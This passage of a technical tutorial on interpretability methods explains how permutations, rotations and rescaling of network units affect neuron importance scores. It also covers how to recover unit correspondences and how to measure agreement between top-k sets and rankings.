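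The same applies to any intermediate quantity a method uses. A method that ablates a neuron by setting it to its mean needs the mean from the network under test. Unit 4 has a mean of 1 in the original and 8 in the twin. Using the original's mean in the twin would give the unit a contribution of 1 × 0.1125 = 0.1125 instead of 8 × 0.1125 = 0.9.

### Why a general rotation leaves no list of neurons

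All of this assumes that each unit in the original model has a counterpart in the twin. Proposition 8.1 in Sweeney's preprint shows that, among orthogonal changes of coordinates, only signed permutations guarantee such a counterpart.

The proof describes a set of coordinates by what it means to keep only those coordinates. For a set S, let P_S be the matrix with ones on the diagonal at the positions in S and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying h by P_S keeps the coordinates in S and sets the rest to zero. To carry out the same edit in a twin whose stream is hG, one returns to the original coordinates, applies P_S, and goes forward again:

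(hG)GᵀP_SG = hP_SG

The matching edit in the twin is therefore GᵀP_SG. If this edit also keeps some set of coordinates and sets the rest to zero, S has a counterpart in the twin. By the proposition, this happens for every set S exactly when G is a signed permutation.

To prove one direction, suppose G is a signed permutation, so row i has a single nonzero entry, sᵢ = ±1, in column π(i). Then GᵀP_SG has sᵢ² = 1 on the diagonal at π(i) for each i in S and zeros everywhere else, which is the matrix for the set π(S). The signs don't matter for lists because they are squared.

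For the other direction, suppose every set has a counterpart, and take the set S that contains only coordinate i. The entry of GᵀP_SG in row j and column k is then GᵢⱼGᵢₖ. A matrix that keeps a set of coordinates has zeros off its diagonal, so GᵢⱼGᵢₖ must be zero whenever j and k differ, and row i can have only one nonzero entry. Because G is orthogonal, its rows have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. Each nonzero entry is therefore 1 or −1, and no two are in the same column, so G is a signed permutation.

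Fixing k at 10, for example, doesn't allow any other rotations. In a stream with more than 10 coordinates, the matrix for a single coordinate is a linear combination of matrices for sets of 10. If G turns all the matrices for sets of 10 into diagonal matrices, it also turns the single-coordinate matrix into a diagonal one, and the rest of the proof follows.

If the twin rotates two coordinates by 45 degrees, the vector (3, 1) becomes about (1.41, 2.83). Setting the first coordinate to zero in the original gives (0, 1), which corresponds to about (−0.71, 0.71) in the twin. Both of the twin's coordinates have changed, so no ablation of a single coordinate in the twin has the same effect.

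Rankings of individual coordinates can disappear too. Suppose the two original coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. After the rotation both variances are 2.5, so neither coordinate varies most in the twin. The data still has one direction with variance 4 and another with variance 1 because, as Karasan notes, a rotation changes the variances of individual coordinates but not the covariance spectrum, the list of variances along the data's principal directions.

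Some rotations preserve particular sets of neurons. If G mixes only coordinates 1 and 2, then any set that contains both or neither still has a counterpart. But a general rotation mixes every coordinate with every other, so only the empty set and the full set have counterparts. We can then compare directions and subspaces rather than neurons.

### Recovering a map that nobody recorded

Sometimes a researcher has a model and a twin but no record of the transformation, for instance because another program rewrote the weights. She then has to match the units by their activations, because the outputs are the same for every twin.

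Researchers developed this kind of matching for separately trained networks. *Convergent Learning* (2015) ran two networks on the same inputs and computed the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the other. It then matched units in two ways, first by giving each unit its most correlated partner, even if two units shared one, and then by requiring a one-to-one matching. The two methods agreed for most units, especially those with high correlations.

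The twin's units need a one-to-one matching with the original's, because the transformation never merges two units. If Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in the original and unit j in the twin, researchers usually choose the permutation π that maximizes the sum of Cᵢ,π₍ᵢ₎ over all units i. *REPAIR* (2022) explains that this is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves without trying every permutation. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reaches the same kind of problem by fitting one network's activations to the other's with least squares, and reports that matching on correlations works equally well. Positive rescaling doesn't affect correlations, so the method also works for rescaled ReLU units. The researcher can then estimate each scale from the ratio of the matched units' standard deviations.

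Matching coordinates by maximizing the sum of their correlations can fail when the twin flips a coordinate's sign. The flipped coordinate's correlation with its true partner is −1, the lowest possible value, so maximizing the sum favors incorrect matches.

Suppose a stream has four uncorrelated coordinates, and the twin flips the signs of the second and fourth. The correct matching scores 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Swapping the partners of the second and fourth coordinates raises the score to 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the algorithm chooses this incorrect matching, in which only the two unflipped coordinates are matched correctly.

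The same happens at any size. When the coordinates are uncorrelated and at least two are flipped, the algorithm can match every unflipped coordinate correctly and pair the flipped ones with each other's partners, so that each flipped coordinate contributes zero to the score. No other matching scores higher. Sweeney proves that the share of correct matches therefore approaches the share of positive signs as the data grows. With random signs, that share is about half, and more data doesn't improve it.

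The solution is to match on the absolute value of the correlation and then read each sign from the matched entry. Sweeney calls this sign-marginalized matching. The method comes from choosing the permutation π and signs sᵢ that minimize the squared difference between matched activations. Expanding the square leaves a constant minus 2 × sᵢCᵢ,π₍ᵢ₎ for each coordinate. The best sᵢ is the sign of Cᵢ,π₍ᵢ₎, which turns the product into |Cᵢ,π₍ᵢ₎|. In the four-coordinate example, the correct matching now scores 4 and the wrong one still scores 2.

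Sweeney tested both methods on three models with known signed permutations, using activations from 30 short texts. The results were very close to the prediction, even though the coordinates of a real residual stream are not perfectly uncorrelated.

| Model | Permutation recovered with signed correlation | Permutation recovered with absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4% | 100% |
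| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 49.5% | 100% |

Matching on absolute correlation also recovered every sign. It needs little text when the two models are exact twins; on TinyLlama, 22 tokens were enough to match all 2,048 coordinates. Exact assignment takes a few seconds for 4,096 coordinates but requires a lot of compute for wider models. A faster method that considers only the 200 best candidates for each coordinate recovered 94.7% of the permutation in Sweeney's test, which would mismatch more than 200 of the 4,096 coordinates.

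In a transformer, the same map applies to the residual stream at every layer, so the researcher can find the map at one layer and check it at another. *REPAIR* applies the same constraint when it aligns networks with residual connections. Each MLP layer needs its own matching. The researcher can't use activations to match ReLU units that output zero on all the test inputs, because a constant has no correlation with anything. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) notes that one can also match units by their values before the activation function, which usually still vary for such units.

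A complete matching doesn't prove that two models are twins, because the algorithm always returns one. Sweeney shuffled the activations so that they no longer came from the same tokens, and the algorithm still paired every coordinate, with negative signs for 49.7% of the pairs. We would therefore expect about half the signs to be negative when there is no correspondence at all. The algorithm also produced a full map between two models from different generations, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but on new text that map predicted the second model's activations worse than guessing each coordinate's average.

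For an exact twin, the researcher can check the recovered map by applying its inverse to the twin's weights, which should restore the original weights apart from rounding error.

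## Which importance scores change when units are rescaled?

Mapping back assigns each of the twin's scores to the right unit, but the scores may still differ from the original model's. In the four-unit network, for example, unit 4 has the highest mean activation in the twin only because the rescaling multiplied its activation by 8. A researcher can work out on paper which scores change under rescaling before running anything on a trained network.

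### How the scale enters each score

Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights w, bias b, activation a and outgoing weights v. The twin multiplies w and b by a positive constant c and divides v by c. The rest of the network receives only the product of a and v, which is the same in both networks. A score that depends only on this product doesn't change, but a score that uses a or v alone usually does.

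The activation a becomes ca on every input, so its mean is multiplied by c and its variance by c². The share of inputs on which the unit is active stays the same if "active" means above zero, but it can change if "active" means above a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

Gradients scale the opposite way, so rescaling divides the gradient with respect to the activation by c. The same rule applies to the weights. Rescaling multiplies the incoming weights by c and so divides their gradient by c, while the outgoing weights are divided by c and their gradient is multiplied by c. Kim derives this rule for the up and down weights of SwiGLU units.

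When a score multiplies the activation by its gradient, the two factors cancel:

(ca) × (1/c)(∂L/∂a) = a × ∂L/∂a

Integrated gradients refines this product. Activation times gradient uses the slope at a single point, whereas integrated gradients averages the slope between a baseline activation a₀ and the actual activation a:

(a − a₀) × average of ∂m/∂a on the line from a₀ to a

Here m is the output of interest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to find the MLP neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "is" or "are" after a subject. In that paper, m is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and a₀ is the neuron's activation on a matching sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural.

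In the twin, a and a₀ are both c times larger, and so is their difference. Each point on the line from a₀ to a has a counterpart in the twin where the rest of the network is in the same state and the slope is 1/c times the original. The factors c and 1/c cancel at each point, so the score is unchanged even when a researcher approximates the average with a few points, as Arora and colleagues do with ten. A baseline of zero also leaves the score unchanged, because c × 0 = 0. A fixed nonzero baseline doesn't preserve the score, because it isn't rescaled with the activation. The factors also cancel in conductance, a variant that moves the network's input along a line and adds up the resulting effects through the unit.

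Arora and colleagues get better results with RelP, a score that takes less compute. RelP uses a copy of the model in which fixed linear factors replace the nonlinear operations, and multiplies the gradient from this copy by the activation or its difference from the baseline. The factors come from the current input and are the same in the model and its twin, so rescaling doesn't change RelP either.

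### Ablation, Shapley values and noise

Zero ablation removes the unit's whole contribution, va, which is the same in both networks. Mean ablation replaces that contribution with v times the mean activation, which also has the same effect in both networks if the researcher measures the mean separately in each.

Asiaee derives a replacement constant that may be better than the mean. Let g and h be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation on each input. The constant that minimizes the estimated increase in loss is

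k = (Σha − Σg) / Σh

with the sums taken over the inputs. Rescaling divides g by c and h by c², so it divides the numerator by c and the denominator by c². The constant k is therefore c times larger in the twin, just like the activation it replaces, and the estimated increase in loss is the same.

Ablating a single unit can be misleading when units interact. For example, two units may each be able to do the other's work, so that removing either one has little effect. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, address this for image networks with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the set S of filters works normally and every other filter is fixed at its mean output. With N filters, the score of filter i is

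φᵢ = (1/N) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The score is thus the average improvement from adding filter i to a set, with every set size given equal weight. Each V(S) comes from a mean ablation, so none of them changes under rescaling, and neither does φᵢ. In practice, Ghorbani and Zou estimate these values from random orderings of the filters, because there are far too many sets to test. Two runs can therefore differ slightly through sampling alone.

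Importance scores based on interventions of a fixed size change when units are rescaled. If a unit's activation in the twin is c times its activation in the original, setting it to 5 in the twin corresponds to setting it to 5/c in the original, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 corresponds to adding noise with a standard deviation of 1/c. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the constant or the noise relative to the unit's own mean or standard deviation.

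The table gives the factor by which each score changes when the twin rescales a single ReLU unit by c.

| Score | Factor in the twin |
|---|---|
| Mean activation | c |
| Variance of the activation | c² |
| Share of inputs with a positive activation | 1 |
| Gradient with respect to the activation | 1/c |
| Norm of the incoming weights and bias | c |
| Norm of the outgoing weights | 1/c |
| Gradient norm for the incoming weights and bias | 1/c |
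| Gradient norm for the outgoing weights | c |
| Activation × gradient | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero or measured baseline | 1 |
| Effect of zero or mean ablation | 1 |
| Shapley value based on ablation | 1 |
| Effect of setting the unit to a fixed nonzero value | Depends on the value |
| Effect of adding a small amount of noise of fixed size | About 1/c |

The same factors apply to a SwiGLU unit if "incoming weights" means the up weights. The gate weights and their gradients don't change. Because c can be negative for these units, the mean activation can also change sign, and norms scale with the absolute value of c. GELU units can't be rescaled this way, so this problem doesn't affect the MLP units of BERT and GPT-2.

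### The four-unit example

The next table shows several of these scores for the four-unit network and its twin, with the twin's values mapped back to the original units. The output is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient with respect to each activation is that unit's outgoing weight. The last two rows show how much setting one unit to 5 changes the mean output.

| Score | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Top-2 set |
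|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation, original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | {1, 2} |
| Mean activation, twin | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 8 | {2, 4} |
| Gradient, original | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.9 | {2, 3} |
| Gradient, twin | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.1125 | {1, 3} |
| Contribution, both | 2 | 3.3 | 4 | 0.9 | {2, 3} |
| Setting the unit to 5, original | 0.5 | 2.2 | 6 | 3.6 | {3, 4} |
| Setting the unit to 5, twin | 10.5 | 2.2 | 6 | −0.34 | {1, 3} |

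The contribution equals the activation times the gradient. It also equals the drop in mean output from zero ablation, and the Shapley value if V is the mean output and ablated units are set to zero. In the original network, the gradient and the contribution pick the same two units, so a researcher who looked only at that network would see no sign that rescaling changes the gradient but not the contribution.

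### Why any ranking is possible

For most scale-dependent scores, a suitable choice of factors can produce any ranking at all. Suppose unit j has a positive score sⱼ, and rescaling the unit by c multiplies the score by cᵖ for some nonzero p. For mean activation p is 1, for variance it is 2, and for the size of the activation gradient it is −1. To give the unit any positive score tⱼ, choose

cⱼ = (tⱼ / sⱼ)^(1/p)

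The new score is then cⱼᵖsⱼ = tⱼ. Each unit has its own factor, so we can choose all the scores freely and rank the units in any order.

For example, rescaling the units in the four-unit network by factors of 1/4, 2/3, 3/2 and 4 changes their mean activations from 4, 3, 2 and 1 to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The outgoing weights become 2, 1.65, 1.33 and 0.225. The rescaling reverses the ranking by activation but leaves the contributions at 2, 3.3, 4 and 0.9.

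The proof requires nonzero scores, since no factor can change a score of zero. It also requires that units in the same layer can be rescaled by different factors. If they all have the same factor, the ranking within that layer stays the same, although a ranking across layers can still change.

Some scores combine gradients that scale in opposite directions, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Kim considers the joint gradient norm of a pair of matrices, such as the query and key weights of an attention head. Let α and β be the squared gradient norms of the two matrices in the original model. If the twin divides the first matrix by c and multiplies the second by c, the score S satisfies

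S(c)² = αc² + β/c²

This score has a minimum of √(2√(αβ)), which it reaches when its two terms are equal. It grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small, and because it varies continuously with c, it takes every value above the minimum.

Kim uses this in Theorem 1 to prove that every strict ranking of two or more such components results from some choice of factors. Kim picks a number T above all the components' minimum scores and any positive number ε, then assigns the components scores of T + ε, T + 2ε, T + 3ε and so on, from lowest-ranked to highest. Each score is above that component's minimum, so some factor produces it. Any set of k components can therefore be the top-k set.

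For example, suppose one head has α = β = 1 and another has α = 9 and β = 4. Their scores are √2 ≈ 1.41 and √13 ≈ 3.61. Rescaling the first head by c = 5 raises its score to √(25 + 1/25) ≈ 5.00, so it now ranks above the second.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is differentiable.
- Each component can have its own positive factor without any change in the network's function or the loss.
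- Both gradients are nonzero for every component.

A loss that includes a penalty on large weights violates the second condition, because rescaling changes the penalty. The third condition is stricter than necessary. If only one of the two gradients is zero, the score is proportional to c or 1/c, and the earlier proof applies. If both are zero, the score is zero at every scale.

The theorem covers standard attention heads and SwiGLU units. In grouped-query attention, it covers groups of heads rather than individual query heads. Kim also applied the construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small text model. Rescaling by factors between 0.159 and 4.53 completely reversed the ranking of the layer's 12 heads, and no logit changed by more than 0.000008.

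### Variance and outgoing weights

Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least and replaces each with its mean. Asiaee's Proposition 2 compares this criterion with the variance multiplied by the squared norm of the outgoing weights. If the twin rescales a ReLU unit by c, then

Var(ca) = c² Var(a), but Var(ca) × ‖v/c‖² = Var(a) × ‖v‖²

Rescaling can put the units with nonzero variance in any order when they are ranked by variance, but it doesn't change their ranking by the product of variance and squared outgoing weight. For example, if unit 4 has a variance of 1 in the original model, its variance in the twin is 64. Its squared outgoing weight falls from 0.81 to about 0.0127, so the product is 0.81 in both models.

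The product Var(a) × ‖v‖² is also the average squared size of the change in the next layer's sums when a unit is replaced with its mean ā, since the replacement subtracts v(a − ā) from those sums. If the next layer produces the logits, the product is exactly the average squared size of the change in the logits.

Asiaee shows that ranking units by variance is justified if the loss has zero gradient on every input and the same curvature (second derivative with respect to the activation) for every input and every unit in the layer. Rescaling a unit by c divides its curvature by c², so if the curvatures are equal in the original network, they are unequal in any twin that rescales units by different amounts. The assumption behind variance-based pruning therefore cannot hold for every version of a network, even though all versions compute the same function.

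Proposition 2 covers rescaling only the units being scored. In a network with several ReLU layers, the units that receive their output can also be rescaled, and this can change the product. Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and feed the same two units in the next layer, with outgoing weights of (2, 1) and (1, 1.5). Their scores are 5 and 3.25. If the second receiving unit's incoming weights are multiplied by 4 in the twin, the outgoing weights become (2, 4) and (1, 6), and the scores become 20 and 37, which reverses their order.

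Asiaee's tests avoid this because they score the last hidden layer, whose outgoing weights lead directly to the logits. In a transformer, an MLP layer's outgoing weights lead to the residual stream, where normalization prevents each coordinate from being rescaled separately.

### Repairs

**Multiplying weights by gradients.** Kim's path-normalized score multiplies the norm of each block of a component's weights by the norm of that block's gradient, then combines the blocks:

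I = √( Σₚ ‖θₚ‖² ‖∂L/∂θₚ‖² )

Here θₚ is one block, such as a head's query weights. If the block is c times larger in the twin, its gradient is c times smaller, so the product of each weight and its gradient stays the same. In the four-unit network, the gradient of the mean output with respect to an outgoing weight is the unit's mean activation. For unit 4, the product is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the original and 0.1125 × 8 = 0.9 in the twin. The score needs no more computation than the raw gradient.

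When a score multiplies the norm of a block of weights by the norm of its gradients, the rescaling factors cancel only if every weight in the block has the same factor. In a network with several ReLU layers, a unit's incoming weights come from units that may each have their own scale. Suppose a unit has incoming weights (3, 4) with gradients (1, 0), which gives a score of 5 × 1 = 5. Scaling the unit that sends the first input by 10 in the twin changes the weights to (0.3, 4) and the gradients to (10, 0), and the score rises to about 40. Taylor pruning scores avoid this by multiplying each weight by its own gradient before adding up the absolute values, which gives 3 + 0 = 3 in both networks.

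A related method divides each squared gradient by an estimate of its average over the data, called the diagonal empirical Fisher (F). Both quantities scale the same way, so their ratio doesn't change. However, researchers often add a small constant λ to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Kim shows that this damping makes the score depend on scale again, because the denominator is F + λ in the original model but effectively F + c²λ in the twin. With F = 0.04, λ = 0.001 and c = 8, the effective denominator rises from 0.041 to 0.104, and the weight's term in the score falls by more than half.

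**Balancing the weights before scoring.** Another approach is to rescale both networks to a standard form and then apply any score. For a pair of matrices A and B, Kim's canonical balancing multiplies B by

c = √(‖A‖ / ‖B‖)

and divides A by the same number, which gives both matrices a norm of √(‖A‖‖B‖). Rescaling the pair beforehand doesn't change the product ‖A‖‖B‖, so the model and its twin end up with the same balanced weights.

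Suppose unit 1 of the four-unit network has incoming weights with a norm of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Balancing multiplies the incoming weights by √(0.5/2) = 0.5, and both norms become 1. In the twin, the norms are 0.4 and 2.5, so the factor is √(2.5/0.4) = 2.5, and both norms again become 1. After balancing, the mean activation is 4 × 0.5 = 2 in the original and 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 in the twin.

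Balancing makes the two networks' answers agree, but those answers still depend on how the researcher balances. For example, including the bias in the norm would give different scaling factors and possibly a different ranking. She has to choose a method in advance and use it for both networks. In a network with several ReLU layers, she also has to balance all the layers together, because the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next. A unit can't be balanced if its incoming or outgoing norm is zero.

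In the eight public models that Kim checked, balancing used scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. The paired weights in these models were already close to balanced, so balancing them changes little. Balancing matters more after a compression tool or other program has rescaled the weights.

**Measuring the effect on the output.** A researcher can also avoid the problem by scoring each component by how much its removal changes the logits:

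I = √( average of ‖z(x) − z₋ⱼ(x)‖² over the inputs x )

Here z(x) is the model's logit vector on input x, and z₋ⱼ(x) is its logit vector without component j. This score depends only on outputs, so it doesn't require a standard form or any cancellation between weights and gradients. Like any ablation, it is practical for a few hundred attention heads but takes a lot of compute for a million neurons.

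### What fails when units are mixed

All these repairs rely on the twin changing only the scale of each unit. Linear layers and attention heads also allow a twin to mix units, and then even activation times gradient can change. Suppose two linear units have activations of 3 and 1 and outgoing weights of 1 and 1, so they contribute 3 and 1 to the output. After a 45-degree rotation, the activations are about 1.41 and 2.83 and the outgoing weights are 0 and about 1.41, so the contributions are 0 and 4. The total is still 4, but removing the first unit no longer has an effect. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and single-unit ablations change for the same reason.

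If the twin mixes coordinates only within a component, such as an attention head, ablating the whole component has the same effect as in the original model, but ablating one coordinate inside it does not. Kim shows that when two full-rank matrices matter only through their product and share at least two coordinates, mixing those coordinates can make the removal of one change the product by any amount above the product's smallest nonzero singular value.

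A pure rotation within a head doesn't change the path-normalized score of the whole head, because rotations preserve both norms. The score can change if the mixing stretches some directions more than others. Canonical balancing doesn't work for individual coordinates because it adjusts only one number per pair of matrices, which isn't enough to undo a mixing matrix.

Kim gives one gradient score that no invertible mixing can change. It measures how steeply the loss changes as the product of the two matrices varies among matrices of the same rank. The score is a single number for the whole pair, so it can rank attention heads but not the coordinates inside them.

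## How is agreement between two sets or rankings scored?

Ranking the four units by mean activation selects units 1 and 2 in the original network and, after mapping back, units 2 and 4 in the twin. The two sets share one unit. A researcher could report this as an agreement of 1/2 or of 1/3, depending on her formula, and two random pairs of units would agree about as well. She therefore has to say which formula she used and what chance would give. (After a general rotation, researchers compare subspaces by their principal angles instead.)

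### Overlap fraction and Jaccard index

Let A be the original's top-k set, B the twin's top-k set after mapping back, and m the number of units in both. The overlap fraction is the shared part of one set:

o = m / k

The Jaccard index divides by the number of units that appear in at least one of the sets. Adding the two set sizes counts the shared units twice, so that number is 2k − m, and

J = m / (2k − m) = o / (2 − o)

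The last step divides top and bottom by k. Both scores run from 0 for no shared units to 1 for identical sets, but J is lower than o in between. For example, an overlap of 1/3 gives a Jaccard index of (1/3) / (5/3) = 0.2. The reverse conversion is o = 2J / (1 + J).

Papers report both overlap and the Jaccard index, and their terms don't always make clear which one they mean. Asiaee calls the Jaccard index "Jaccard overlap". Kim reports the same median agreement between top-3 sets of attention heads as an overlap of 1/3 in one table and a Jaccard index of 0.20 in another. A value of 0.333 means that a third of the units match if it is an overlap, but half if it is a Jaccard index.

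The conversion works for a single comparison and for a median, because it keeps results in the same order, but it doesn't work for a mean. For example, if two twins have overlaps of 0 and 1, the mean overlap is 1/2, which the formula converts to a Jaccard index of 1/3, while the actual mean Jaccard index is 1/2.

When the sets differ in size, some papers divide the overlap by the size of the smaller one. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked the neurons that make the language model Pythia-1b match a verb to its subject ("the key is", "the keys are") during training. Their set had 42 neurons at one point and 21 at the next, all of them among the original 42. Dividing by the smaller set gives 21/21 = 1, while the Jaccard index is 21/42 = 0.5. Twins' sets can also differ in size if a method keeps every unit above a fixed score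 instead of a fixed number of units. Jaccard is the safer choice there, because dividing by the smaller set would give a set containing the whole layer a score of 1 against any other set.

The score also depends on whether the researcher compares the sets before mapping the twin's positions back to the original units (raw overlap) or after (mapped overlap). In the four-unit network, the top two by contribution are units 2 and 3 in the original and positions 1 and 4 in the twin, so the raw overlap is 0 and the mapped overlap is 1. The top two by mean activation are in positions 1 and 2 of both networks, so the raw overlap is 1 and the mapped overlap is 1/2. The wrong method therefore scores higher on raw overlap here. In a large layer with randomly reordered units, raw overlap is close to chance for every method.

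### What chance would give

Suppose we draw two sets of k units at random from a layer of n. Each unit in the first set has a probability of k/n of also being in the second, so the expected number of shared units is k × k/n = k²/n, and the expected overlap fraction is k/n. Putting k²/n in place of m in the Jaccard formula gives

J ≈ (k²/n) / (2k − k²/n) = k / (2n − k)

This is an approximation because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. The exact average is slightly higher, and the error is noticeable only for small sets. With 3 heads out of 12, the formula gives 0.143 and the exact average is 0.164.

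The smallest GPT-2 model has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. With k = 50, two random sets from the same layer share 50²/3,072 ≈ 0.81 neurons on average, which is an overlap of 0.016 and a Jaccard index of 0.008. They share none about 44% of the time, and five or more only about 0.1% of the time. An overlap of 0.1, which is five shared neurons, would therefore be well above chance.

If each set contains n neurons, half the layer, the chance overlap is 1/2 and the chance Jaccard index is (n/2) / (3n/2) = 1/3. Asiaee checked this with a selector that picks units at random. Its mean Jaccard index was 0.333 (standard deviation 0.030) when keeping 128 of 256 units and 0.356 (standard deviation 0.092) when keeping 32 of 64. A Jaccard index of 0.35 would therefore be no better than chance in these layers. For sets of 50 neurons from a layer of 3,072, the same index would mean that about 26 of the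 50 match.

To put results for different k and n on one scale, subtract the chance level and divide by the largest possible improvement over it:

corrected overlap = (o − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

Chance-corrected overlap is 0 at chance, 1 for identical sets, and negative when the sets share fewer units than random ones would. For two sets of equal size, it equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. A raw overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.59 when each set contains 50 of 3,072 neurons, but only 0.2 when each contains half the layer.

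The correction also removes an ambiguity in pruning studies, which can compare either the units a method removes or the units it keeps. In one of Kim's audits, the original and its twin each lost 22 of 144 attention heads, and 18 of these were the same. The Jaccard index of the removed sets is 18/26 = 0.69. But the kept sets have 122 heads each and share 118, so their Jaccard index is 118/126 = 0.94. The corrected overlap is 0.79 for both.

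A uniform random draw from all neurons can be the wrong comparison. Suppose a score is always zero for inactive neurons, and only 1,000 of the 3,072 neurons are active on the test inputs. Random sets of 50 from those 1,000 share 2.5 neurons on average, about three times as many as sets drawn from all 3,072. Part of the agreement between two lists may then only show that both exclude inactive neurons.

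### Scoring whole rankings

A top-k set leaves out the order of the units and everything below the cutoff. Rank correlations use the complete order. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the units' ranks in the two lists. If there are no ties and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's two ranks, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ looks at every pair of units and asks whether both lists put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders,

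τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Both are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones.

By mean activation, units 1 to 4 rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the original and 4, 2, 3 and 1 in the twin. The absolute rank differences are 3, 0, 0 and 3, and their squares sum to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. Only one of the six pairs, units 2 and 3, keeps its order, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. Ranking by gradient gives the same top-2 overlap as mean activation, 1/2, but its ρ is −0.2. When units are ranked by contribution, ρ and τ are both 1.

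Spearman's ρ between two random rankings of n items has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). That is 0.02 for 3,072 neurons but 0.30 for the 12 heads in one layer of a small transformer, so a ρ of 0.3 between two rankings of those heads is weak evidence of agreement.

Rank correlations can be almost perfect when the top-k sets have nothing in common. Take 1,000 units and let the top ten trade places with the next ten, so that ranks 1 to 10 become 11 to 20 and the reverse. Twenty units each move by ten places, so the squared differences add up to 2,000 and

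ρ = 1 − 12,000 / 999,999,000 ≈ 0.99999

Two rankings of 1,000 units can have a high rank correlation ρ even when their top-10 sets share no units. If instead the top ten stay in place and the other 990 units are in random order, the top-10 overlap is 1 but ρ is close to 0. This second case is probably common with neurons, since most have scores near zero and small errors are enough to reorder them.

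Rank-biased overlap lies between these two approaches. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, developed it for lists such as search results, where the first places matter most and two lists may share only some items. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write it as

RBO = ((1 − p)/p) × Σ A_d pᵈ

where the sum runs over depths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and A_d is the overlap fraction of the two top-d sets. The number p, called the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths have 65% of the weight. The score is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

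For the activation ranking in the four-unit network, the overlap at depths 1 to 4 is 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, and we can treat it as 1 at greater depths. The rank-biased overlap is then 0.33 with p = 0.5 and 0.83 with p = 0.9, so the score means little unless the researcher also reports p. The second value is high because p = 0.9 puts most of the weight on depths 4 and beyond, where the overlap has to be 1 because both rankings contain the same four units.

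The next table compares the two 1,000-unit cases. The values for the shuffled case are averages over random orders.

| Score | Top ten trade places with the next ten | Top ten stay, the rest shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 overlap and Jaccard index | 0 | 1 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.99999 | 0.03 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.9996 | 0.02 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Each of these scores supports a different claim. For a claim that 50 specific neurons carry out a task, or an experiment that deletes 50 neurons, the relevant score is the overlap or Jaccard index at k = 50, reported next to its chance level. Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ suits a claim about all the neurons, such as that importance rises with a neuron's layer. Rank-biased overlap suits a claim that the first few neurons matter most, in a particular order, when the ranking has no natural cutoff.

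*A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides software for comparing two sets, two rankings, or a set with a ranking. The last case can arise when a researcher has only an unordered list of neurons from a published paper and wants to compare it with a full ranking from a twin.

### Ties and near-ties at the cutoff

Suppose that only 40 of a layer's 3,072 neurons have nonzero scores on a small set of prompts. A top-50 set must then include ten of the 3,032 neurons tied at zero, and many programs take the first ten by position. If the twin only rescales the units, those ten are the same neurons and the overlap is 1. If the twin reorders the units, they are almost certainly different neurons, and the overlap drops to about 0.8 solely because of how ties are broken, even though every neuron's score is the same.

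Corsi and Urbano describe the same effect in search results. When programs break ties by document ID, tied documents appear in the same order in both lists, which inflates the similarity score. Breaking ties at random avoids the inflation but adds noise. The two methods gave rank-biased overlap scores that differed in the first two decimal places in 10% of comparisons between real search systems and 66% of those between synthetic rankings.

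Their alternative is to count tied units fractionally. If a group of tied units occupies ranks t to b and the cutoff k falls inside the group, each of its units counts as

c = (k − t + 1) / (b − t + 1)

which is the share of possible orderings in which that unit makes the cut. Units above the group count as 1 and units below it as 0. The overlap is then the sum over all units of the product of their two values of c, divided by k. This equals the average overlap from breaking the ties at random, without the noise.

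In the example, the tied group runs from rank 41 to rank 3,072, so c = 10/3,032 ≈ 0.003. The overlap is (40 + 0.03)/50 ≈ 0.80 whether or not the units have moved. It falls short of 1 because two random choices from the 3,032 tied neurons rarely coincide. Dividing by the list's score against itself, also 0.80, corrects for this. For comparisons in which neither ranking is the reference, such as between a model and its twin, Corsi and Urbano adapt a correction for ties from statistics. It is simpler to choose a cutoff that doesn't split the tied group, in this case k = 40.

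Scores based on counting produce many ties. With 30 prompts, the share of prompts on which a neuron is active can take only 31 values, so among 3,072 neurons an average of 99 share each value.

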